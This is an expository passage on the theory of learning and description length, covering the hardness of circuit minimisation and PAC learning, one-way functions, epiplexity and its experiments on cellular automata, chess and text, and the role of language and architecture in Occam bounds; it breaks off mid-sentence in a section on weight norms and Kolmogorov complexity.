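The *minimum circuit size problem* is a simple version of the search for short descriptions. The input is a table of a function's outputs on all $2^n$ inputs of $n$ bits, plus a number $s$, and the task is to decide whether a circuit with at most $s$ logic gates computes the function. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, so the problem is in NP. It has no fast algorithm if one-way functions (explained below) exist. However, Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026), in *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*, describe its NP-hardness as still open despite attempts since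 at least the 1970s. One reason is that the usual kind of proof would require constructing functions that provably need large circuits, which is a famous unsolved problem.

A learner faces a different task, since it has labels for only some of the inputs. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that this version is NP-hard, using reductions that involve randomness. His theorem concerns two kinds of data source:

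- In one, a fast program of $s$ bits labels every example correctly. The program computes a *parity*: it checks whether the number of ones in certain positions of the input is odd.
- In the other, no program does noticeably better than guessing, even with unlimited running time, unless it is longer than $s$ by a factor that grows slowly with $n$.

Telling the two apart is NP-hard. Solving linear equations is enough to find a parity that fits, but it is hard to decide whether a rule that fits has a short description. Hirahara also proved that the minimum circuit size problem is NP-hard if the table has blanks that the circuit may fill in any way.

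His NP-hardness proofs are unconditional, but the conclusion that no fast algorithm exists still depends on the assumption that NP-hard problems are hard even for randomised algorithms. More recent results mostly show that larger differences in size are also hard to detect, but they rely on stronger assumptions. In *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size*, Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues (2026) studied *monotone* circuits, which have AND and OR gates but no NOT gates. The table compares the results; the 2025 entry is by Shuichi Hirahara and Rahul Ilango.

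| Work | Cases that are hard to tell apart | Assumptions behind the hardness proof |
|---|---|---|
| Hirahara, 2022 | An s-bit program fits, or only somewhat longer ones could | None |
| Hirahara and Ilango, 2025 | A circuit of size s computes a complete table, or every circuit is larger by a constant factor | Secure proofs of a certain cryptographic kind, and two lower limits on circuit size |
| Cavalar and colleagues, 2026 | A monotone formula of size n fits, or no monotone circuit of size n to the power c does | A standard logic problem takes exponential time, even with randomness |
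| Goldberg and colleagues, 2026 | A circuit of size s fits, or no polynomially larger circuit beats guessing | Secure program obfuscation exists, and no proof system for logic is close to the best for every statement |

In the monotone case, $c$ can be any number above 1. Writing down a circuit of size $n^c$ takes roughly as many bits as there are labels in the sample, so the task amounts to distinguishing highly compressible labels from labels that monotone circuits can't usefully compress. The result covers only learners that must return a monotone circuit, whereas the result by Goldberg and colleagues covers learners that may return any circuit of reasonable size, which is closer to ordinary machine learning.

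### One-way functions

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so typical inputs may still be easy. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied typical inputs and found an exact link with cryptography. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate, because recovering the primes from the product seems hard. Private-key encryption, digital signatures and much else are possible if and only if one-way functions exist.

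Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if $K^t$ is *mildly hard on average*. Mildly hard means that, for some polynomial $p$, every efficient algorithm gets $K^t$ wrong on at least a fraction $1/p(n)$ of the strings of each sufficiently large length $n$. The equivalence needs no assumptions and holds for every polynomial time limit at least slightly above $n$. No one yet knows whether the two equivalent statements are true.

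One direction of the proof uses a function that takes a number $\ell$ and a string of bits, runs the first $\ell$ bits as a program for $t$ steps, and returns $\ell$ together with whatever the program printed. Someone who could reverse this function could try each $\ell$ for a string $x$ and find the smallest for which some program prints $x$, which is $K^t(x)$. The function produces some strings more often than others, but a counting argument shows that the imbalance is too small to make this method fail. So if $K^t$ is hard to compute, the function must be hard to reverse at least some of the time, and a standard construction turns it into a fully one-way function.

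The other direction uses *pseudorandom generators*, which stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. They can be built from one-way functions. A generator's output has a short description, consisting of the seed and the generator's program, whereas real coin tosses almost never do. An efficient algorithm that computed $K^t$ for every string could therefore tell the two apart. An algorithm that is right only for most strings might fail on exactly these outputs, which are rare. Liu and Pass therefore built a generator that stretches its seed only slightly and preserves almost all of the seed's randomness, so that its outputs are too common for the algorithm to fail on all of them.

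This theorem has little direct bearing on trained networks, because it concerns uniformly random strings, nearly all of which are incompressible. For strings of 10,000 bits, always giving 10,000 bits as the length of the shortest description is right to within about 13 bits, give or take a constant, for all but about one string in 10,000. The hard part is getting the last few bits of the length right and dealing with the rare exceptions.

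### The entropy of a known circuit

Entropy can also be hard to compute, even for someone who knows exactly how the data arise. McAllester and Stratos proved a limit for people who have only samples. Suppose instead that someone has the complete design of a circuit that turns random input bits into an output string. The design determines the output's entropy, but computing it by trying every input would take $2^{300}$ runs for a circuit with 300 input bits.

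Goldreich and Vadhan (2010), in *On the complexity of computational problems regarding distributions (a survey)*, explain that estimating this entropy to within one bit is as hard as any problem in the class *statistical zero knowledge*. The class includes a version of the discrete logarithm problem, on which some encryption schemes rely, so an efficient method for estimating entropy would break those schemes. Allowing a larger error, up to almost the size of the circuit, doesn't make the task easier.

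A cryptographic example shows why inspecting the circuit may not help. One function gives every $n$-bit input a different output, so random inputs produce $n$ bits of entropy. Another maps two inputs to each output, which leaves $n-1$ bits. Cryptographers have designed functions of both types that no efficient algorithm can tell apart if a problem called *learning with errors* is hard. *Estimating the entropy of shallow circuit outputs is hard* (Gheorghiu and Hoban, 2020) uses related functions to show that, under the same assumption, comparing entropies is hard even for circuits with a fixed number of layers. A neural network with known weights and noise is a similar object, so knowing everything about it gives no general method for computing the information in its layers. But these circuits are specially designed, and a trained network may be easier to analyse.

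### A short rule that nobody can learn

A *pseudorandom function* is a family of functions, one for each secret key. Anyone who has the key can compute the function quickly, but nobody without the key can efficiently tell the function from a random one. A practical example is the standard cipher AES with a 128-bit key, keeping only the first bit of each output. Suppose someone picks a key, draws inputs at random and labels each input with that bit.

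The labels follow a very short rule. If the decoder contains the cipher, a description of the rule needs only the 128-bit key. The Occam bound for a model with no training errors then gives the number of examples that are enough for an error of at most 1% with 99% confidence:

$$n=\frac{128\ln 2+\ln 100}{0.01}\approx 9{,}300.$$

A learner with unlimited time could try every key and return any that fits. After 150 examples, that key would almost certainly be the right one. A wrong key agrees with each label about half the time, so the chance that any wrong key fits all 150 is about one in four million.

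But there are about $3.4\times10^{38}$ keys, and at $10^{18}$ keys per second the search would take about 11 trillion years. Cryptographers know of no attack that is much faster. A large network could memorise the 9,300 labels but would be wrong on about half of new inputs, just as if the labels were random. A prequential code with any feasible learner would use about one bit per label, although 128 bits and the cipher would be enough to specify all of them. Epiplexity, covered in the next section, avoids this mismatch by including the limit on computation in its definition.

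Leslie Valiant observed in 1984 that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn pseudorandom functions, which follows from their definition (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*). That theorem applies to families of functions whose keys grow without limit. Trying every 128-bit key takes a fixed number of steps, which counts as efficient asymptotically, however large the number is, so the belief that AES is infeasible to learn rests instead on decades of failed attempts to break it. Even the asymptotic theorem depends on an assumption, because pseudorandom functions exist only if one-way functions do.

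Knowing the right architecture doesn't necessarily help. In *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, Daniely and Vardi (2021) proved that even shallow ReLU networks can compute functions that are hard to learn from Gaussian inputs, assuming that a particularly simple kind of pseudorandom generator exists.

In other cases, extra data can replace computation. Blanc and colleagues constructed a class of functions that each encode the solution to a logic puzzle with $n$ variables. Most inputs have the label 0 and give no information about the solution. The rest specify the puzzle, and their labels are bits of its solution, encoded so that the whole solution can be recovered from most of the bits. A learner with unlimited time needs only one informative example, because it can solve the puzzle itself. A fast learner can collect the encoded bits instead, which takes a number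 of examples proportional to $n$. If the assumption about logic problems in the monotone-circuit result holds, learning from less than a certain fraction of that number takes exponential time.

The class has a VC dimension of 1, which classical theory uses to calculate how many examples are enough for a learner with unlimited time. Bounds based on counting bits also assume unlimited time. Blanc and colleagues proved that a fast learner can need far more examples, whatever kind of model it returns. Theirs was the first such result based on NP-hardness rather than on cryptographic or similar assumptions.

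### Short instead of shortest

The shortest description cannot be computed, but a compression bound does not need it to be valid. The 0.38-kilobyte description of an MNIST network gives a valid guarantee whether or not a description half as long exists. However, nobody can say how much a better code would tighten that guarantee.

It is weaker against the hardness results, because many of them also cover nearly shortest descriptions. Zimand (2024), in *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if compressing strings to almost the shortest length is hard on average for some source that a computer can sample efficiently. Hirahara and Nanashima (2026), in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, proved a similar equivalence for estimating the length of the shortest program that labels most examples correctly,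 even if the estimate may be wrong by a large constant factor. So if cryptography is possible, no efficient method finds nearly shortest descriptions for every source that has them.

A description much longer than the shortest is often good enough for a learner. In Hirahara's problem, any parity on inputs of 1,000 bits takes at most 1,000 bits to describe, one for each position. With 100,000 examples, the Occam bound limits the error of any parity that fits them all to about 0.7%, at 99% confidence. A much shorter program would reduce the number of examples needed, but a parity found by solving the linear equations already has a good guarantee.

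The hardness results also leave open how hard it is to find the shortest description of ordinary data. NP-hardness means that some inputs are hard, and the average-case results require only that some source produces inputs that are hard on average. Hirahara built his hard cases from cryptographic tools, such as schemes for splitting a secret among several people, and there is no particular reason to expect photographs or English text to resemble them. Researchers have found short descriptions of networks trained on such data, but only for the datasets they have tried, and no theorem implies that natural data are easy.

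The reply therefore preserves the guarantees, but it doesn't explain why gradient descent finds compressible networks. A compression bound starts from a network that already has a low training error and a short description. If one-way functions exist, no efficient training method can find every short rule that exists, so the success of gradient descent on photographs must depend on something specific to the data, the architecture and the training procedure, which a code length doesn't identify. Gradient descent also doesn't reliably find short solutions when they exist. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, standard optimisers failed to find a simple transformer that a later section describes.

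## How description length changes when computation is limited

A pseudorandom generator can stretch a 1,000-bit random seed into a million bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 1,000 bits, because all its randomness comes from the seed. Its Kolmogorov complexity is only slightly higher, since a program can store the seed and run the generator. A time limit on the program makes little difference, because the generator is fast. But an observer with limited computation who doesn't know the seed can't predict any of the bits meaningfully better than by guessing.

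Information measures that ignore limits on computation assign almost no information to what AlphaZero learned. This DeepMind system reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. The rules fit in a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is short, yet the trained networks have tens of millions of weights. With unlimited computing power, a short program could play perfectly by searching every line of play to the end. Finzi and colleagues argue that a measure of what a learner can extract from data must depend on the learner's computing power.

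### A two-part code with a time limit

In January 2026 they proposed splitting the information in a dataset into a structural part, *epiplexity* (short for "epistemic complexity"), and a random part, *time-bounded entropy*. Let $X$ be a random dataset of $n$ bits, and let $T$ be a limit on computing steps. A program $P$ qualifies as a model only if, within $T$ steps, it can both draw a random dataset and calculate the probability $P(x)$ that it gives to any dataset $x$. The best model is the qualifying program with the shortest two-part code:

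$$P^\star=\arg\min_{P}\Big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\Big[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\Big]\Big\}.$$

Epiplexity, $S_T(X)$, is the length of this program in bits, $|P^\star|$. Time-bounded entropy, $H_T(X)$, is the average number of bits needed to encode the data once the program is known. These definitions follow the MDL principle but exclude slow programs. A conditional version, for tasks such as classification, gives the program the inputs and counts only the bits for the labels.

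A generator can't serve as the model of its own output, because a model has to calculate probabilities. Running the generator on random seeds produces samples quickly, but calculating the probability of a given string requires finding the seeds that produce it.

*Sophistication*, which Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988, also separates structure from noise, but for single strings and with unlimited computation. Simply adding a time limit doesn't work. A small interpreter that runs any program and stops after a fixed number of steps would then count as the model for every string, so no string would have more than a small constant amount of structure.

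### Noise, repetition and pseudorandomness

The table compares three sources of a million bits. The small constants depend on the programming language.

| Source | Shannon entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | small constant |
| 0101… or 1010…, equally likely | 1 | about 1 | small constant |
| Pseudorandom generator, 1,000-bit seed | at most 1,000 | about 1,000,000 | small constant |

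For coin tosses, the obvious model gives every string the same probability. Its program has a constant length $c$, so the model and data parts of the code add up to at most $n+c$ bits. The data part needs at least $n$ bits, the Shannon entropy, which leaves at most $c$ bits for the model. The repeating strings need a short program that states both, and one more bit to indicate which occurred.

For the generator, Finzi and colleagues prove that

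$$H_{\text{Poly}}>n-2-n\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad S_{\text{Poly}}\le c+n\varepsilon.$$

"Poly" means that the time limit can be any polynomial in $n$, and $\varepsilon$ is the greatest advantage any efficient test has in distinguishing the generator's output from coin tosses. For a secure generator, $n\varepsilon$ is negligible.

The proof turns any fast model into a test that accepts the strings on which the model saves at least $t$ bits compared with coin tosses. Since probabilities add up to one, at most a fraction $2^{-t}$ of all strings can pass. The generator's outputs can pass with probability at most $\varepsilon$ higher, because otherwise the test would distinguish them from random strings. Summing over $t$ shows that the model saves at most about $1+n\varepsilon$ bits on average on these outputs. The data part therefore takes nearly all of the $n+c$ bits available, leaving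 almost none for the model.

So a short deterministic program has raised the time-bounded entropy from about 1,000 bits to about a million. Such a program can't increase Shannon entropy or Kolmogorov complexity by this much.

### Structure that no learner could find

Since noise and simple patterns both have low epiplexity, it isn't obvious that anything has a high value. Finzi and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist (in a form secure against somewhat stronger attackers than usual), there is a sequence of random variables $X_n$ on $n$ bits with

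$$S_{\text{Poly}}(X_n)=\Omega(\log n),$$

meaning that epiplexity grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of $n$. This is very slow growth. Going from a million bits to a million million only doubles the guaranteed amount. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this is far less than the growth they estimate for natural data.

The proof uses a pseudorandom function with a fixed key, and each sample is a random input followed by the function's output. A program that stores the key predicts the outputs perfectly. Any one program that doesn't contain the key can do nearly as well for only a negligible share of keys. There are so few programs shorter than about $\log n$ bits that, for some key, none of them predicts well, and the best model for that key must be longer. The proof doesn't show which key this is.

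The definition of time-bounded entropy limits how long a program can run, but not how long a learner can take to find it. For the AES labels in the previous section, if the key is fixed and there are enough labels, the shortest code is a fast program containing the cipher and the 128-bit key. The labels therefore have almost no time-bounded entropy, even though no feasible learner could find the key or predict them. The definition treats the labels as noise only if the key is drawn at random as part of the data source.

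In 2020, Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a related measure, "V-entropy", as part of a theory of *usable information*. Finzi and colleagues describe it as the shortest average code length that any model in a chosen family can achieve. If the family contains only fast models, V-entropy also treats pseudorandom output as noise. But it doesn't include the length of the model. Suppose the family contains a ten-line program that determines one set of labels and a million-line program that determines another. V-entropy is zero for both sets, whereas epiplexity, given enough data, is much higher for the second.

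Finzi and colleagues also object that V-entropy ignores the time needed to find a model, and say that their own limit covers training and use together. Their practical estimates do cover both, but their formal definition does not, as the stored key shows.

### Estimates from training runs

In practice, the search covers only neural networks. A network with $N$ weights takes about $6ND$ operations to train on $D$ tokens, and another $2N\mathcal D$ to encode a dataset of $\mathcal D$ tokens. The procedure trains networks of many sizes for different lengths of time and chooses the run with the shortest total code within the compute budget. The data part of the code is the network's loss on unseen data, scaled to the size of the dataset, and the model part comes from a requential or prequential estimate.

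Since the requential code is valid, such a run gives an upper bound on the shortest total code. It doesn't give one on epiplexity, because the best program might have a longer model part and a much shorter data part. The prequential estimate takes less compute but, as explained in an earlier section, is not a bound. The identity that justifies subtracting one code length from the other also doesn't hold for time-limited programs. The prequential estimate is typically several times the requential one, although similar datasets rank in much the same order under both.

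### Three cellular automata

An *elementary cellular automaton* is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. A fixed rule, one of 256 possible, determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues gave transformers a row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later. They varied the transformers' width from 16 to 512 and their depth from one to nine layers, and estimated both quantities for 100 million tokens.

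| Rule | Behaviour | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | periodic | falls quickly, then levels off | low | low |
| 30 | chaotic | hardly falls | close to the maximum | close to zero |
| 54 | complex, partly predictable | keeps falling slowly | medium | high |

Under cellular automaton rules 15, 30 and 54, the first row completely determines the last, so the last row has no Shannon entropy given the first. Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's state, so after 48 steps the flips cancel and the row has shifted by 48 places. The networks could learn nothing from the chaotic patterns of rule 30, while rule 54 produces moving shapes that collide in regular ways.

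The result for rule 30 depends on searching only neural networks. A short program can apply the rule 48 times to 64 cells in 3,072 cell updates, which takes less computation than running even the smallest of these networks. That program would predict every row perfectly, so the time-bounded entropy would be close to zero under the formal definition with the same budget. A low estimate of epiplexity therefore shows only that the networks that were tested didn't learn any structure.

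In another experiment with rule 54, some networks predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others first wrote out every fourth row. At small compute budgets, the direct networks gave the shorter total code, and epiplexity rose with computation. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks gave the shorter code, and the estimated epiplexity suddenly dropped. Finzi and colleagues think that the step-by-step networks had learned the simple rule, while the direct networks had to learn a longer list of shapes and collisions. They expect such drops to be rare with natural data, where more computation usually reveals more structure.

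A model can also need structure that the program generating its data doesn't use. In one test, each sequence began with a table of probabilities for moving between eight symbols, followed by 512 symbols drawn using it. When part of the table was missing, the networks learned to infer the missing probabilities from the symbols seen so far, which the generating program never has to do. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when all or none of it was, because the networks then had to read part of the table and infer the rest.

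### Chess in two orders

Shannon entropy doesn't depend on the order in which data is described. The bits for $x$ plus the bits for $y$ given $x$ equal the bits for $y$ plus the bits for $x$ given $y$. This equality can fail when computation time is limited. Let $f$ be a one-way function that gives every input a different output. Calculating $f(x)$ from $x$ takes almost no extra bits, but recovering $x$ from $f(x)$ isn't feasible. Finzi and colleagues prove that the total time-bounded entropy is higher when $f(x)$ is described before $x$, by an amount that eventually exceeds any multiple of $\log n$.

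One experiment tested the effect of data order using games from the chess site Lichess. One version of each game listed the moves and then the final board, and the other put the final board first. Working out the board from the moves is easy, but predicting the moves from the board requires guessing how the game got there. The networks had between 1 million and 160 million weights and were trained on about five billion characters. At larger compute budgets, the board-first version had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, but the difference disappeared at small budgets.

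They then fine-tuned networks of 10 million weights on 50,000 examples of each of two other tasks. On chess puzzles, which were given as lists of moves, the two versions did equally well. On judging which side was ahead, and by how much, the board-first network was significantly more accurate. Finzi and colleagues attribute this to a richer understanding of the board, but the task's format may also explain it. The judging task required the network to read a board and predict what followed. The board-first network had done this throughout its training, whereas the other network had seen boards only at the end of a game.

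### Text and images

Finzi and colleagues also compared five billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, with a budget of $6\times10^{18}$ operations. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images had the most total information, but over 99% of it was random detail in individual pixels. Qiu and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, later reported the same ordering of text and images.

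For larger datasets, they used published *scaling laws*, which are formulas for how loss falls as networks and training sets grow. If the part of the loss due to limited data is $(D_0/D)^\beta$, the prequential estimate for a dataset of $\mathcal D$ tokens approaches

$$S_\infty=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,D_0^{\beta}\,\mathcal D^{\,1-\beta}$$

nats as computation grows without limit. The constants they use give the following values for a trillion tokens, converted to billions of bits.

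| Data | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 | 2,660 |
| Images, as learned codes | 14 | 4,800 |
| Video, as learned codes | 7.5 | 1,660 |
| Images, as pixels | 5.0 | 3,330 |

The comparison depends on what counts as a token, because a word fragment and a pixel are different units. Representing images with learned codes instead of pixels nearly triples the figure. The formula also gives a higher value when loss falls more slowly as data is added, so a high score may reflect either rich structure in the dataset or networks that learn from it inefficiently.

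### Performance on other tasks

The Occam bound allows a larger generalisation gap when a model's description is longer. Finzi and colleagues see a benefit in the longer description, because a network that has learned more structure may be able to reuse it on other tasks. This is compatible with the bound, which covers new examples from the same source rather than different tasks. Finzi and colleagues present epiplexity as a guide to choosing data, not models, and emphasise that a high value doesn't guarantee success on any particular task.

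Su, Potapczynski and colleagues reported some evidence for the link in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (August 2026). Two of them had worked on the original paper, and the team describes the link as largely untested until then. They trained a separate network on each of the five largest parts of the Pile, a collection of text and code, using 15 billion tokens each time. The prequential estimate had a correlation of 0.88 with average accuracy on seven other tasks (p = 0.05). With only five data points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.99.

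Su and colleagues also developed a method that chooses training data by its predicted gain in epiplexity. They compared it with unselected data and with ADO, an earlier selection method that favours data on which the loss is falling fastest. The table shows average percentage accuracy on ten tasks.

| Weights | Unselected | ADO | Selected by epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 38.7 | 39.4 | 39.5 |
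| 1.3 billion | 42.2 | 42.8 | 43.3 |

The gain over ADO is within the variation between training runs for the smaller network. For the larger one, it is half a point, which exceeds that variation but is based on three runs per method. These results are consistent with the hypothesis, but favouring data with rapidly falling loss might help for other reasons.

*Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither estimator naturally gives a signal for each training batch that takes little compute and that gradient descent could follow directly. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as a static measure of how much structure is available, regardless of how learning is carried out, and offers a complementary account of what learning in finite time requires.

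Li (2026) makes a more direct criticism in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, using two artificial datasets. Dataset A had a highly regular background, but only 10% of its sequences contained the pattern needed for a later task. Dataset B had a less regular background, and 95% of its sequences contained the pattern. A measure of total learned structure ranked A higher in all three training runs, but when Li changed the background, the network trained on B was more accurate in two of the three.

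The experiment doesn't test epiplexity, because the measure it used was essentially the lowest loss on held-out data. Low loss can mean that the data were easy to predict, in which case epiplexity would be low. But a dataset can be full of structure that is useless for a given purpose, so no measure that ignores the task, including epiplexity, can rank datasets correctly for every task.

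## What the choice of language and architecture contributes

A description has a length only in some language, and the Occam bound holds for any language fixed before anyone sees the data. This makes the lengths look arbitrary. Algorithmic information theory has a standard answer, the *invariance theorem*. Take two universal computers $U$ and $V$, and write $K_U(x)$ for the length of the shortest program with which $U$ prints the string $x$. Then there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $x$,

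$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+c.$$

Because $U$ is universal, it can run $V$'s programs through an interpreter. Placing this interpreter in front of $V$'s shortest program for $x$ gives a program for $x$ on $U$, so $c$ is the length of the interpreter. Swapping the two computers gives a limit in the other direction.

The constant becomes negligible when the data is long enough, but real models and datasets are finite, as *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* points out. Suppose the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, the length of 1,250 characters of code. The table shows how those bits affect the gap term of the Occam bound with 50,000 examples and 99% confidence.

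| Description in the shorter language | Gap term | Gap term with 10,000 more bits | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.01 | 0.26 | 26 points |
| 350 bits | 0.05 | 0.27 | 22 points |
| 8,000 bits | 0.24 | 0.35 | 12 points |

For a model with no training errors, the extra 10,000 bits raise the sharper form of the bound by 14 points, whatever the original length. With five billion examples, they would add less than a tenth of a point in every row. The choice of language can therefore decide whether a bound for CIFAR-10 is useful, but it hardly matters for a dataset the size of a large text corpus unless the constant is far larger, and the theorem sets no upper limit on it.

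The theorem also applies only to universal languages. A list of weights for a network of fixed size is not a universal language, because such a network can't compute every computable function. The theorem therefore sets no limit on how much two codes for a network's weights can differ in length.

### Architecture as part of the code

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, a two-part code consists of a set of hypotheses, such as all possible settings of the weights; a mapping from each setting to a function; and a prior over the settings. The architecture is the mapping. A decoder needs the architecture to recover the function from a file of weights, and with a different architecture it would get a different function from the same file. The Occam bound does not favour any architecture, but every description length that researchers put into it depends on a particular one.

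The code can describe the architecture first and then use a fixed number of bits for each weight, as in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. Describing the architecture may take very few bits. Choosing one of 1,000 architectures listed in advance takes about 10 bits, which adds less than 0.02 percentage points to the gap term of an 8,000-bit model. But that choice could determine whether the trained weights take 8,000 bits or 80,000.

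If we apply one random rearrangement of the 1,024 pixel positions to every CIFAR-10 picture, in training and in testing, the entropy of the pictures and their mutual information with the labels stay the same. This is because anyone who knows the rearrangement can reverse it.

In a fully connected network, each neuron in the first layer has a separate weight for every pixel. If the pixels of every picture are shuffled in the same way, rearranging those weights to match cancels the shuffle exactly. If the random starting weights have the same distribution for every pixel, the rearranged start is just as likely as the original. Standard optimisers treat all these weights alike, so the two sets of weights still match after every training step. The network therefore learns equally well from shuffled pictures, and any code that treats all pixel positions alike gives the trained weights the same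 average code length with or without the shuffle.

A convolutional network applies the same small filter, perhaps three by three pixels, at every position in an image. After the shuffle, the nine pixels under the filter come from scattered places in the original, so no setting of the filter can detect an edge. Later layers would have to bring the scattered pixels back together, which takes more bits, if it is possible at all. The shuffling experiments by Lotfi and colleagues and by Zhang and Louis, described earlier, agree with this reasoning.

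Describing a random rearrangement of 1,024 positions takes $\log_2(1024!)$ bits, or about 8,800. If the language allows an unshuffling step before the convolutions, adding that step recovers the original network with about that many extra bits, which would raise the gap term of an 8,000-bit model by about 11 points. Someone who knew the shuffle before seeing the data could build it into the decoder without adding bits to the model's description, so the number of extra bits depends on what the language already contains.

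### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorems* state that no preference among functions is better than any other on average over all possible functions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version that follows from counting. Suppose there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ labels, and a learner has seen the correct labels of $m$ inputs. Then $k^{n-m}$ functions agree with those labels. For any unseen input, each of the $k$ labels is correct under $k^{n-m-1}$ of these functions. Every learner's accuracy on the unseen inputs, averaged over these functions, is therefore $1/k$, the same as guessing.

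In their example, the inputs and labels are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit. Most people would guess that each number goes to itself, so 0 goes to 0. But the function

$$x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)\pmod{19}$$

also fits, and sends 0 to 9. A preference for small classes of functions doesn't settle the matter. The straight lines $a_1x+a_0$ form a class of 361 functions, but so do the cubics $x^3-4x^2+a_1x+a_0$, which include the rival. The second class looks contrived, but the counting argument treats the two alike.

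Micah Goldblum and colleagues replied in 2023 that the average over all functions is irrelevant to real problems. Nearly all functions in that average have no short description, whereas real datasets tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity, and neural networks are biased towards low complexity too. They reported that architectures designed for images could compress datasets from unrelated domains. They also found that language models are more likely to generate low-complexity sequences, even when their weights are random.

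Blier and Ollivier's prequential code saved over 120,000 bits on the CIFAR-10 training labels, which supports the claim about data. A code fixed in advance can save that much on at most a fraction $2^{-120{,}000}$ of all possible labellings, so the CIFAR-10 labels are clearly not a random draw from them.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept the observation but ask what the complexity is relative to, and why we should expect the next dataset to resemble the previous ones. Inferring this resemblance from past success is itself a learning problem, with whole datasets in place of single examples, so the same counting applies. They illustrate this with a model of evolution in which each creature computes a fixed function and survives a day only if it answers that day's input correctly. Selection improves accuracy on new inputs only if the initial population already favours some functions. If that population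 contains all functions on the 19 numbers in equal proportions, the survivors answer a new input correctly only one time in 19, however many days have passed.

This regress matters less for explaining past generalisation than for justifying predictions about future problems. If photographs and convolutional networks share a bias, this helps explain why the networks have generalised, even if nobody could have justified the bias in advance. Goldblum's experiments are evidence for such an explanation, but they don't show how much each architecture's particular preferences contribute. "Low complexity" also doesn't distinguish the convolutional network from the fully connected one in the shuffling example.

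Training on data from many different programs doesn't remove the need for a bias either. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the outputs of random programs, aiming to approximate a universal predictor. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the training data don't determine the answers on unseen inputs, so the data alone can't explain the networks' success there. The architecture or the training method must also contribute.

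### Simplicity from a vantage point

*Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, predicts data by combining the predictions of all possible programs, weighting each program of $L$ bits by $2^{-L}$. The predictions depend on which universal computer runs the programs. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that, for sequences of any given finite length, a suitable computer can produce any pattern of preferences. The philosophers Herrmann and Sven Neth have both argued that this undermines appeals to simplicity.

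Neth (2023) argues that two common defences of Solomonoff induction don't work together. The first is that the choice of universal computer matters less as data accumulate, because the predictions from different computers converge. The second is that Solomonoff induction, though uncomputable, has computable approximations. According to Neth, these approximations don't always converge, so a practical learner can't rely on more data to remove the influence of its language.

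Ebtekar and colleagues give up on simplicity in an absolute sense and prefer programs that are *accessible* from an *information vantage point*, which is all the information a learner already has. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone who knows where to find a copy can specify it in three words. Formally, they give the universal computer access to a string $q$, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web, and call the resulting predictor $M^q$. Let $L(M^q,x)$ be its total log loss on the data $x$, in bits. For any other predictor $\mu_p$ with code $p$, they prove that

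$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\le MI^q(p:x)+c,$$

where $c$ depends only on the computer. The term $MI^q(p:x)$ is the number of bits that having $p$ as well as $q$ saves in describing the data. A predictor with next year's sports results in its code can do much better than $M^q$, but nobody can write that predictor today. They also prove that no short program can create such information, even with access to random numbers.

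This makes the choice of computer less arbitrary, because any language a learner can already use is part of $q$. It also brings architecture into the theory. A short command can now download a transformer, so transformers are accessible in a way that they weren't in 1960. But the guarantee is only that no accessible alternative predicts much better than $M^q$, not that $M^q$ predicts well, and people with different information will get different predictions.

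The theory also ignores computing time. For labels produced by the AES cipher, $M^q$ would lose at most about 128 bits, plus a constant, compared with a predictor that has the key, although no feasible learner can find it. Ebtekar and colleagues leave time-limited versions to future work. The Occam bound doesn't allow a snapshot of the web in the decoder for a network trained on CIFAR-10, because the snapshot contains the CIFAR-10 labels.

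Evidence that real networks resemble this ideal is preliminary. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that, in wide feedforward networks, disproportionately many weight settings compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. But a narrow network isn't the same as a short program, and it isn't known whether this bias extends to all short programs.

### Program length and the size of the weights

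Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, connects program length with weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. The theorem concerns *looped transformers*, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly and add a position to their working memory each time, so they can carry out any computation if they run long enough. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step $\delta$, up to some maximum. For any function $f$ that a program can compute on every input, and any $p\ge1$,

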